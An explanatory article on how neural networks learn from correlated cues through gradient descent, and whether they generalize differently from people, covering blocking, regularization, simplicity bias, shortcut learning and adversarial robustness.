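# How machine learning systems learn from statistical regularities without explicit hypotheses, and whether they generalize differently from people

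## What it means to learn without a hypothesis

In machine learning, programs acquire their behavior from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Most current systems are artificial neural networks, which use large collections of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cow". Training changes the weights a little at a time, in the direction that makes the output less wrong. It never involves picking out one property of the input, hypothesizing that this property decides the answer, and testing the hypothesis. People who learn a new category in a laboratory often do something much closer to that. Psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the two ways of learning cause learners to generalize differently, meaning to treat cases they have not met before differently.

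Machine learning and cognitive science have long borrowed from each other. Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin published experiments on human concept learning in 1956. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) trace the first decision-tree algorithms, which sort cases by checking one feature after another, to that work. Cognitive scientists also proposed multilayer neural networks as a way to generalize without the brittleness of symbolic rules.

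### Category learning and function learning

Most of the comparisons between people and networks rest on two laboratory tasks. In one, category learning, the participant guesses the category of each object and then learns the right answer. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) used a typical procedure. Each image stayed on the screen for one second. The participant chose one of five categories, found out whether the choice was right and, if it was wrong, saw the correct label. Participants completed a training block of 60 such trials, then a test block of 40 new images without feedback. In the main experiments, they went through this cycle five times.

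The experimenter uses the test images to find out what the participant has learned. A feature, which psychologists also call a cue, is any property of an input that a learner can use to predict its label or value. During training, two features such as overall shape and color may both predict the same category, so the experimenter cannot tell from correct answers which one the participant is using. A test image can then combine the shape of one category with the color of another, and the category the participant chooses shows which feature they used.

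Older experiments mostly used much simpler objects, such as artificial figures that vary in a few obvious ways. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths explain in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)* that researchers did this because a mathematical model of categorization needs a description of each object as the participant perceives it. Nobody can inspect that perception directly, but a simple figure makes the description easy to write down. However, such figures are far removed from the things people normally categorize.

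In function learning, the participant predicts a quantity instead of a category. They see a number or the length of a bar, predict a second number, and then see the true value. After enough pairs, the experimenter tests them on new inputs, some between the training inputs and some outside their range. Predicting outside the range, called extrapolation, is harder because the training examples give no direct evidence about what happens there. Category learning and function learning correspond to classification and regression in machine learning, so a researcher can give a network the same examples and feedback as a person.

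### How a network learns from its errors

Supervised learning is training with known correct answers. A network is made up of units that multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and pass the sum through a simple function. The most common function, as Battleday and colleagues describe it, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives a score for each category. A formula compares these scores with the correct label and returns one number, the error. For each weight, calculus then gives the amount the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many examples.

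To illustrate how learning without a hypothesis differs from hypothesis testing, suppose a learner must tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. The mushrooms vary in eight features, such as cap color, smell and gill spacing, and each feature has two possible values.

One learner starts by testing whether cap color shows which mushrooms are poisonous. The first mushroom has a red cap and a pungent smell and is poisonous. The second has a white cap and no smell and is edible. Both fit the hypothesis that red caps are poisonous. The third has a red cap and no smell but is edible, so the learner drops cap color and tries smell. It has formed no view about the other six features.

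The other learner is a network with a single unit and eight weights, all zero at the start. Code each feature as +1 where a mushroom matches the first one and −1 where it differs, and let the target be +1 for poisonous and −1 for edible. After each mushroom every weight moves by one tenth of the error times the value of its feature. If the six remaining features happen to be the same on all three mushrooms, the weights develop like this:

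| Mushroom | Score before the change | Weight of cap color | Weight of smell | Weight of each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, pungent, poisonous | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| White, odorless, edible | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Red, odorless, edible | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.32 | −0.12 |

The third mushroom, which refuted the rule about caps, only lowers the weight of cap color from 0.24 to 0.16, and it raises the weight of smell. The six other features were the same in all three mushrooms, but they now count towards "edible" because two of the three were edible. If those features are irrelevant, further examples would correct this, but again by small shifts in all eight weights.

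Practical networks are larger than this one, and they don't start with a list of eight features. An image classifier receives pixels, and its earlier layers learn to respond to useful patterns through the same kind of weight change. Many of the studies with images use a convolutional neural network, or CNN, which slides small pattern detectors across the whole picture so that it can find an edge or a patch of fur anywhere in it.

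### What "no explicit hypothesis" can mean

An explicit hypothesis is a rule about which features matter that the learner represents as a candidate, tests against examples, and keeps or drops. The claim that a network has no explicit hypotheses can mean that it doesn't use them while learning, that the trained network doesn't contain them, or that it can't report them. One of these can be true while another is false, and people often switch between them when arguing about human and machine learning.

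The mushroom network learns without a hypothesis in the sense that, at every moment during learning, it has eight graded weights and no candidate hypothesis that the next mushroom could eliminate. The same is true of larger networks when they learn by changing their weights, which is called in-weights learning. A trained network can also pick up a pattern from the examples in its current input while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and whether anything like a hypothesis forms during it is a separate question.

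A system that never tests candidate rules may still learn a compact one. If smell alone separates the mushrooms, and training includes enough varied examples, the weight of smell grows and the other seven weights shrink towards zero. The network then behaves as if it followed the rule "pungent means poisonous". Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) report a less trivial example in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of images and digits. In the version for people, the images and digits formed a ring around a query image, and the right answer was always the digit three steps clockwise from the matching image. In a transformer that had learned from varied examples, the researchers found that one part linked each image to the digit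 three places ahead, and another searched for the image that matched the query. Gradient descent had produced a procedure simple enough to state in a sentence, without testing it as a hypothesis. However, this network was unusually easy to interpret because it had only two layers. Ilievski and colleagues describe the typical product of statistical learning as a black box that gives no insight into how it will generalize.

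Stating a rule is a separate ability. The small transformer could output only digits, so it could not report the procedure it carried out. People, too, often sort things correctly without being able to say how. Ilievski and colleagues associate explicit rule learning with domains where people can put the relevant features into words, and observe that people can describe at least part of a concept even where their knowledge is mostly implicit. A stated rule is also weak evidence of how a learner made a judgment, since the learner can sort by one feature and name another.

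People do not always learn by testing hypotheses. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) reports on a study by the cognitive scientist Jake Russin, who holds that people look like rule-based learners in some circumstances and like incremental learners in others. His group reached this view by training an AI system in which a flexible and an incremental mode of learning interacted much as working memory and long-term memory do in people. The result shows that one system can produce both patterns, but not whether the brain produces them in the same way.

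### Why examples alone do not decide how to generalize

However a learner works, its examples alone do not determine how it should label new cases. Suppose mushrooms are described by eight features with two values each, which allows 256 different mushrooms. A learner that has studied 100 of them has not seen the other 156, and there are 2<sup>156</sup> ways (roughly 9 × 10<sup>46</sup>) to label those as edible or poisonous that are consistent with the examples. Any given new mushroom is poisonous in exactly half of these labelings. If all of them were equally likely, no method of learning could do better than random guessing on the new mushrooms. The "no free lunch" theorem generalizes this idea. According to Ilievski and colleagues, it says that statistical learners without prior knowledge all generalize equally well when averaged over every possible distribution of data.

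Function learning has the same gap. Someone who sees that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6 will probably predict 8 for an input of 4. The rule "double x, then add (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)" fits the three pairs just as well but predicts 14.

When several generalizations fit the data equally well, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it prefers. Every learner needs some inductive bias to generalize at all. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy example in which a network's bias differs from people's. They trained a plain three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, number of white pixels, or location. It did well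 on new pictures of the same sort, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the stars and moons in other places, so it had been using location. People typically tell such pictures apart by shape.

Geirhos and colleagues would call location a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change. They add that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the training pictures showed that the network's choice was wrong. They also note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A network's design is thus one source of its inductive bias. For people, Ilievski and colleagues point to common-sense expectations about physical things and behavior, which come from evolution, experience or both.

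### Three explanations of the differences

When people and networks generalize differently from the same examples, the cause may be their different mechanisms and capacities. Malhotra and colleagues take this view of visual categories. A person can hold only a few features in working memory and attends to some at the expense of others, whereas a CNN has no comparable limit and can use any feature that helps predict the label. They also propose a way to test this explanation against its main rival, that the bias comes purely from the learner's environment. A bias from the environment should shift when the learner moves to one with different statistics, while a bias from a mechanism or limited capacity should largely persist.

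Ilievski and colleagues give a broader version, distinguishing generalization as a process (learning from examples), a product (what the learner ends up with) and an operator (applying that product to new cases). For the mushrooms, the product might be the rule "pungent means poisonous" or a list of eight weights. On their account, people tend towards sparse abstractions that they can combine and carry over to new domains by analogy, while statistical AI learns patterns and probability distributions. These different processes yield different products, which generalize differently. The paper is a perspective by 25 researchers that grew out of a seminar in May 2024, and it reports no new experiment. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it on 15 September 2025, according to Bielefeld University's *humans and machines learn differently* (2025). Ilievski and colleagues acknowledge that the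 type of algorithm does not map simply onto the form of generalization, and they call large language models' ability to learn from a few examples in context remarkable.

A rival explanation is that the difference comes from the training data. Malhotra and colleagues quote two groups who hold this view. CNNs trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained CNNs on a modified version of the collection, found that they relied on shape, and concluded that the preference for texture came from the ImageNet pictures rather than the networks' design. Katherine Hermann and colleagues produced a similar change by altering the training images in naturalistic ways. They attributed the apparent contrast between people and CNNs mainly to "differences in the data that they see". On this view, a network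 with experience more like a person's would use features more as a person does.

Some researchers think the difference is smaller than people suppose. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave 530 people and a set of transformers the task with images and digits, and varied how often the same images repeated during training. Both groups learned to recall stored answers when images repeated often, and to work out the answer from the sequence in front of them when images varied. People and transformers responded "in very similar ways", they write. The one clear exception they report is that people learned better when the varied examples came first, while transformers gained nothing from that order. They also warn against taking the resemblance as evidence that people and transformers run the same algorithm.

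## How gradient descent draws on every correlated input at once

In the mushroom example, every weight changed after every mushroom, including the weights of features that had nothing to do with poison. The formula for the gradient shows why, and it is easiest to work out for logistic regression, a network with a single unit that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its inputs are fixed features, so the calculation doesn't cover how a deeper network learns to detect features.

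### The first step from zero weights

Call the cues x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, and their weights w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and so on. The unit computes a score, s = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …, and gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). If the correct label y is either +1 or −1, the error on one example is the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + e<sup>−ys</sup>)

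The loss is near zero when the score is large and has the same sign as the label, and it grows as the score moves towards the wrong label. Its derivative with respect to a single weight w<sub>j</sub> is −q·y·x<sub>j</sub>, where q = 1/(1 + e<sup>ys</sup>) is the probability that the unit currently gives to the wrong label. Gradient descent moves each weight against its derivative. With a step size of η, the change is

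change in w<sub>j</sub> = η × average of (q·y·x<sub>j</sub>) over the training examples.

If all the weights start at zero, every score is zero and q is ½ for every example. The first step is therefore

change in w<sub>j</sub> = (η/2) × average of (y·x<sub>j</sub>).

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) trains the simpler of its two models with this loss and this starting point.

For a cue coded +1 or −1, the average of y·x<sub>j</sub> is the share of examples on which the cue matches the label minus the share on which it doesn't. A cue that matches 60% of the time scores 0.2, while one that matches 30% of the time scores −0.4, so it gets a negative weight and becomes evidence for the opposite label. The formula for w<sub>j</sub> includes no other cue, so one pass through the examples gives some weight to every cue that correlates with the label, however weakly, without ranking or selecting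 cues.

However, a cue gains weight this way only if it correlates with the label on its own. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous when it has either a red cap or a pungent smell but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Each cue then matches the label half the time, and neither gains any weight. A single unit cannot learn this rule, but a network with a layer of hidden units between its inputs and its output can, because it can combine the cues into a new feature.

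The hidden weights of such a network start at random values instead of zero, but the first step is similar in one respect. According to *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022), the first gradient step in a two-layer network changes the hidden weights by approximately a rank-one matrix, meaning that the weights of all the hidden units shift along one shared direction, some further than others. This matrix contains information about the training labels. The result describes only the start of training, and nonlinear networks can later make little use of inputs that predict the label well.

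### One strong cue and 101 weak ones

Using every correlated cue can work much better than using only the best one. Suppose one cue matches the label 90% of the time and 101 others each match it 60% of the time. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so for a given label, knowing that one cue is wrong doesn't help predict whether the others are.

A learner that uses only the strong cue is right 90% of the time. A majority vote of the weak cues is right about 98% of the time. On average 60.6 of the weak cues are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, and the vote fails only when 50 or fewer are right.

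The first step of gradient descent gives the strong cue a weight proportional to 0.8 and each weak cue a weight proportional to 0.2, so the strong cue counts as much as four weak cues. When the strong cue is right, at least 49 weak cues must also be right for the classifier to be right, compared with 53 when the strong cue is wrong. After this single step, the classifier is right about 99% of the time. With unlimited data, further steps would bring the weights to the logarithms of each cue's odds of being right, 2.20 and 0.41. The strong cue would then count as much as about 5.4 weak cues, but accuracy would still be about 99%.

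A learner that tests one cue at a time would struggle to find the weak cues. Over n trials, the match rate of a useless cue varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n, so 100 trials are needed for 60% to lie two standard errors above chance. If each trial tests only one cue, testing all 101 weak cues takes about 10,000 trials. Even then, a cue that truly matches 60% of the time reaches the threshold in only about half of these tests.

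Gradient descent uses the same 100 trials to estimate every weight, without testing whether any particular cue works. The estimates are noisy, since a weak cue's average of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.1. But the errors in the 101 estimates partly cancel, and a one-step classifier trained on 100 examples is still right about 98% of the time. A hypothesis tester could get much of this benefit by recording every cue on every trial and going back over the record. Serial testing is inefficient because it involves attending to one cue at a time and forgetting the others.

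### How cues compete after the first step

After the first step, q varies across examples. It is small where the unit already gives the correct label a high probability, and large where the unit is badly wrong. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, describes the gradient as the prediction error multiplied by the features used to make the prediction, so an example the model already predicts well contributes almost nothing. A cue now gains weight only if it helps reduce the error that the other cues have left. In the speculative essay *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019), Schaub similarly argues that the gradient in neural networks generally strengthens features that correlate with the target but don't yet have enough weight.

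If the error is the squared difference between the score and a target t, each example changes the weights by

change in w<sub>j</sub> = η × (t − s) × x<sub>j</sub>.

This is the delta rule, which produced the weights in the mushroom table. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) derives it as one step of gradient descent on squared error. Widrow and Hoff published the rule in 1960, and engineers used it to cancel noise on telephone lines. *Keeping it simple* (2020) recounts that Rescorla and Wagner rediscovered it by accident in 1972 while working on animal and human learning. In *From Conditioning to Category Learning* (1988), Gluck and Bower extended the Rescorla-Wagner model to people learning to diagnose hypothetical patients from their symptoms.

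The best-known sign of competition between cues is an effect called blocking. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. It then gets food after the light and a tone together, and afterwards responds only weakly to the tone alone. The delta rule predicts this because the light already predicts most of the food, so little error is left for the tone to reduce.

*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) calculates the effect exactly. Training one cue alone for p trials at a learning rate of α leaves a fraction (1 − α)<sup>p</sup> of the error. With a learning rate of 0.2 and eight trials in each phase, the tone ends with a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.49 if the first phase had trained an unrelated cue instead of the light. The paper also proves that a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a cue by a fixed amount whenever it occurs with the outcome, produces no blocking. The first step of logistic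 regression from zero weights resembles the Hebbian rule because q is the same for every example, so cues start competing only at the second step.

Blocking does not prove that animals follow the delta rule. *PALMS* (2026), a paper on software for simulating conditioning models, notes that psychologists interpret the effect in several ways. The paper simulates blocking with both the Rescorla-Wagner model and a version of Mackintosh's model, in which the attention a cue receives changes with experience.

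### Why identical cues share the weight

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples perfectly with infinitely many combinations of weights. Gradient descent on squared error finds one of them, and the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains which one and why.

Each update adds a multiple of a training example to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they are always a sum of multiples of the training examples. Call the solution that gradient descent reaches w, and suppose that w + v also fits the examples perfectly. The difference v must then have no effect on any training prediction, which in geometric terms means that v is at right angles to every training example. It is therefore also at right angles to w, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

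|w + v|² = |w|² + |v|².

The solution w is called the minimum-norm solution because every other perfect solution has a larger sum of squared weights. The result depends on the starting point, because no update changes any part of the initial weights that is at right angles to all the examples. It also depends on the loss. Logistic loss, unlike squared error, never reaches exactly zero, so the weights of a logistic unit that separates its training examples keep growing. Many programmers add a small penalty on the sum of squared weights, a method called ridge regression when the loss is squared error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, with a small penalty, gradient descent ends close to the minimum-norm solution wherever it starts.

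Suppose two cues have the same value on every training example, and the target equals this value. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Their sum of squares is 1 for weights of 1 and 0, 13 for weights of 3 and −2, and ½ for weights of ½ and ½, which is the smallest possible. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches ½ and ½, because both weights get the same update on every example. The weights stay equal under logistic loss for the same reason.

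An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares, removes this preference for sharing. The L1 total is 1 for weights of 1 and 0, for ½ and ½, and for any other split without a negative weight, so the penalty does not favor one split over another. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves that any strictly convex penalty, such as the sum of squares, gives identical cues identical weights, whereas the L1 penalty allows more than one solution. When cues are highly correlated but not identical, the L1 method tends to keep one and drop the others, and which one it keeps is largely arbitrary. Zou and Hastie consider this a drawback in genetics, where researchers may have thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples, and want to find all the genes in a biological pathway.

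The L1 penalty can also remove weak cues. If two uncorrelated cues have unpenalized weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a penalty on squared weights divides both by the same number, which might give 0.4 and 0.1. An L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from both, stopping at zero, which might give 0.55 and 0. The L1 result looks more like what a person would get by testing the cues and dropping one, but the calculation still adjusts all the weights together.

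### What happens when a cue disappears or reverses

Sharing the weight and relying on one cue give different results only when the cues come apart. Let both cues be +1, so that the correct score is also 1, and then change one of them:

| Change to the cues | Score with weights ½ and ½ | Score with weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Cue 1 removed (set to 0) | ½ | 0 |
| Cue 2 removed | ½ | 1 |
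| Cue 1 reversed | 0 | −1 |
| Cue 2 reversed | 0 | 1 |

A learner that shares the weight between the cues still chooses the right category after losing either one, though with a weaker score. In function learning, the same loss would halve the predicted quantity. If either cue reverses, the two cancel out and the learner can only guess. A learner that relies on cue 1 is unaffected by any change in cue 2, but it has no evidence when cue 1 disappears and is consistently wrong when cue 1 reverses. The two learners have the same score averaged over which cue changes, but the score varies less between cues when the weight is shared.

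With many identical cues, the shared score keeps the right sign as long as fewer than half of them reverse. In the example with 102 cues, the effect of a change depends on whether it affects the strong cue or all the weak ones:

| Condition at test | Strong cue alone | Majority vote of weak cues | One-step classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Strong cue removed | 50% | 98% | 98% |
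| Strong cue reversed | 10% | 98% | 95% |
| All weak cues removed | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| All weak cues reversed | 90% | 2% | 5% |

The one-step classifier handles every change well except the last. It relies on many cues, which protects it only if they don't all fail together.

### Many weak features and an adversary

An attacker can make many weak features fail together. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple mathematical model to show how reliance on many weak features could cause this.

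In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is a small number that sets how informative the feature is, not the step size.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one weak feature is right only about 51% of the time. The average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.8% of the time. The first step of gradient descent from zero gives the strong feature a weight proportional to 0.9 and each weak feature a weight proportional to 0.03. On a typical example, the weak features together contribute 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 9 to the score, ten times as much as the strong feature.

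An adversary who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, but can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then all point to the wrong label, and a classifier that relies on their average goes from almost always right to almost always wrong.

No other classifier can avoid the problem in this model. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time without an adversary. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of examples, where it usually conflicts with the weak features. To keep its errors to 1% overall, the classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The adversary creates the same kind of conflict on the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so it will be right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all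 examples. In general, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of δ without an adversary is right at most δ × p/(1 − p) of the time under attack, where p is the fraction of examples on which the strong feature is right.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training leads to the vulnerable solution for a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a different loss, and they say that the proof adapts easily to logistic regression. The weak features all get equal weight, for much the same reason as identical cues do, and together they outweigh the strong feature. Accuracy is above 99% without an adversary and below 1% with one. If the training examples include the adversary's changes, the classifier relies on the strong feature alone and is right 95% of the time with or without an adversary. More data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and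 robustness, because the theorems already assume complete knowledge of the distribution.

The group then trained a linear classifier by gradient descent to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only slightly correlated with the label. It classified 92% of new images correctly, but only 15% when an adversary could change each pixel by up to a fifth of its range. A second classifier, trained against the adversary, put its weight on a few strongly correlated pixels and classified about 75% of attacked images correctly. Its reported accuracy on unchanged images is only 70%, which is odd because the adversary could leave an image unchanged, so accuracy on attacked images should be no higher.

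The toy model shows that a classifier can be vulnerable because it uses real information, even when nothing is wrong with the optimization. But the model's features were chosen so that no classifier could be both accurate and robust. The proof doesn't show that photographs are like this, so experiments on image features have to test it.

### Where using every cue fails

Pooling weak cues helps most when their errors are largely independent. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* makes the same point about decision trees, whose majority vote improves accuracy if their errors "aren't too correlated". If the 101 weak cues have a correlation of only 0.1 with each other once the label is fixed, their majority vote is right about 73% of the time instead of 98%. Adding more cues of the same kind would never raise that much beyond 74%.

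In the extreme case, the 101 weak cues are copies of a single cue. The first step still gives each copy a weight proportional to 0.2, because it sets each weight without adjusting for the other copies. Their combined weight is proportional to 20.2, against 0.8 for the strong cue, so the classifier follows the copied cue and is right 60% of the time. If the step size is small enough, later steps correct this. Adding weight to the copies soon stops reducing the error, while the strong cue keeps gaining weight until it decides the answer.

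Small samples cause a different problem, because a cue that has nothing to do with the label will still match it slightly more or less than half the time. Over 100 examples, such a cue's average of y·x<sub>j</sub> is typically about 0.1 in size, half that of a real 60% cue, and gradient descent treats both in the same way. Tsipras and colleagues call this "hallucinated" information and suggest that it could account for some of the weight on uninformative pixels. One such cue does little harm, but many together do more. After one step on 100 examples, the classifier with 102 useful cues is right about 98% of the time. Adding 1,000 irrelevant cues lowers its accuracy to about 89%, slightly worse than the strong cue alone. Adding 10,000 instead lowers it to about 68%, and it would take roughly 10,000 training examples to bring it back to 98%.

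Statisticians call this problem noise accumulation. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* studies a classifier that treats the features as independent and compares their averages in the two categories, much like the one-step classifier. With enough irrelevant features, this classifier can do as badly as random guessing. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) explains that the signal stops growing once all the useful features are included, while the harm from noise grows with the square root of the number of features.

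Leaving out informative cues can even make a model more accurate. In *On Feature Selection, Bias-Variance, and Bagging*, Munson and Caruana analyzed how the sources of a model's error changed as feature selection progressed. The most accurate set often excluded some weakly relevant features, because the gain from adding them was smaller than the increase in variance.

An L1 penalty helps most when nearly all the features are irrelevant. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) reports that, for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed to learn well grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. With a penalty on squared weights, it grows at least in proportion to that number in the worst case. Going from a thousand irrelevant features to a million doubles the logarithm, while proportional growth would require a thousand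 times as many examples.

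## Which regularities a network learns first and which it neglects

A single unit that starts from zero gives some weight to every cue that correlates with the label. Networks with hidden layers also change all their weights at once, but they often learn one regularity long before another, and they can ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple regularities first, and sometimes only those. A related effect appears even in networks with only linear units, where the equations that describe learning have an exact solution.

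### Why a hidden layer favors strong regularities

Each unit in a deep linear network only adds up its weighted inputs. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) that a hidden layer changes the course of learning in such a network. It does so even though it doesn't let the network compute anything new, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the original inputs.

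*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) splits the training data into separate regularities, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. For example, when a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one regularity separates animals from plants, and another separates the bird from the fish. The first is stronger because it accounts for more of the training data. If the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the network starts with small weights, it learns each regularity almost independently of the others.

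Let s be the strength of a regularity and a the amount of it that the network has learned so far, which rises from near zero to s. The signal passes through one weight on its way into the hidden layer and another on its way out, and a is the product of the two. Gradient descent changes each weight by the remaining error, s − a, times the other weight. If the two weights start out equal, the product changes at the rate

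τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time constant that gets shorter as the learning rate increases. At first both weights are tiny, so each holds back the growth of the other. The product grows exponentially during this phase, at a rate proportional to s. Starting from a<sub>0</sub>, it reaches half of s at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a<sub>0</sub> − 1).

Without a hidden layer, the error changes the single weight directly. Saxe and colleagues show that every regularity then follows the same curve, s(1 − e<sup>−t/τ</sup>), if it starts at zero. With a<sub>0</sub> = 0.001 for the deep network, the two kinds of network compare as follows:

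| Strength of regularity | Half learned, no hidden layer | Half learned, one hidden layer | Share learned by 2τ, no hidden layer | Share learned by 2τ, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7τ | 1.3τ | 86% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.7τ | 3.5τ | 86% | 5% |

If training stopped at 2τ, the deep network would have learned the strong regularity and almost nothing of the weak one.

A network without a hidden layer learns everything at the same speed only when its inputs all vary equally. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) shows that the time course of its learning depends on the variances and correlations of the inputs. In a deep linear network, the speed depends instead on how strongly inputs and outputs are related, according to *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*.

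Saxe and colleagues also simulated a network with nonlinear hidden units on the same task and found similar learning curves, though they warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a wider class of networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. In this account, most hidden units stay close to zero for a long time while they slowly turn towards whatever correlates best with the remaining error. One unit then grows quickly and the error drops. The other units repeat the process on the error that is left, so the loss falls in steps, with a new feature learned at each step.

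A strong regularity is not necessarily a simple one, and researchers use "simple" in several senses. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that networks first learn how categories differ in their averages, then how features vary together, and later more complicated statistics. Language models' predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. Separate research finds that networks learn smoothly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Biderman and colleagues note that nobody has unified these findings. They suggest that networks may just favor frequent patterns, and that these tend to be simple in natural data.

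### How delay turns into neglect

In the linear theory, a network learns weak regularities late, but it does learn them if its hidden layer is large enough. Saxe and colleagues show that a network with fewer hidden units than there are regularities learns only the strongest ones.

A large network can also neglect a cue when another cue predicts the same label. As in blocking, the cue that the network learns first leaves little error for the other to reduce. Researchers call this gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of it. Training with the cross-entropy loss can capture only some of the predictive features, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) summarize it in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

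The effect can be severe. Suppose cue A is 3 for one category and −3 for the other, while cue B is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, so either cue alone predicts the category perfectly. Each cue reaches the output through its own linear hidden unit. A cue's total weight is the product of the weights into and out of its unit, and it starts at 0.001 for both cues. Under the logistic loss, the logarithm of A's total weight grows three times as fast as that of B's.

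When A's weight has grown 2,000-fold to 2, B's has grown by only the cube root of 2,000, to 0.013. The network now gives the correct label a score of about 6 and the wrong label a probability of only 0.25%, so the error signal is about 200 times weaker than at the start. For B's weight to reach 1, A's would have to reach a million. If A were missing at test time, the network would give the correct label a probability of 50.3%.

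A single unit without a hidden layer, starting from zero, would give B a third of A's weight. At the same total score of 6, B would contribute 0.6, so B alone would give the correct label a probability of 65%. In both networks, learning one cue reduces the error left for learning the other, but the separate hidden units turn a moderate difference in learning speed into a very large difference in weight.

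*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) showed that practical image classifiers can neglect a useful regularity. The researchers made each image by joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a color photograph from CIFAR-10. One category always paired a zero with a car and the other always paired a one with a truck, so a network could use either half of the image, or both. After training, replacing the photographs with random ones made almost no difference to accuracy, but doing the same to the digits reduced it to about chance. The networks had ignored the photographs, although such networks can learn to tell cars from trucks.

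### Predictivity and availability

Zeros and ones are easier to tell apart than cars and trucks, but the two halves of the joined images were equally informative about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They note that the measure of feature strength in the work on gradient starvation mixes the two.

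To vary how well a feature predicts the category separately from how large it is in the input, the experimenters generated artificial data with two features. Each feature followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of μ for one category and −μ for the other. The feature's sign identifies the correct category 90% of the time when μ is 1.28, and 85% of the time when μ is 1.04. They then multiplied each feature by a chosen amount, spread it over 100 input numbers along a random direction, and added the results. Multiplying a feature by 64 makes it much larger in the input but adds no information about the category.

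An ideal classifier would still make some use of the 85% feature. With the two features correlated at 0.6 within each category, it would give the 90% feature about two and a half times as much weight. Hermann and colleagues compared trained networks with this ideal by testing them on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features. They scored each network's reliance from −1, if its decisions followed only the more predictive feature, to +1, if they followed only the more available one. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the ideal classifier's. The ideal score here is about −0.67, so a network can have a sizable shortcut bias and still follow the more predictive feature more often.

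When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could prefer the less predictive feature. When an 85% predictive feature was amplified 64 times more than a 90% predictive one, the bias toward the amplified feature grew with the number of layers. Networks with nonlinear hidden units also had a larger bias than otherwise identical linear ones.

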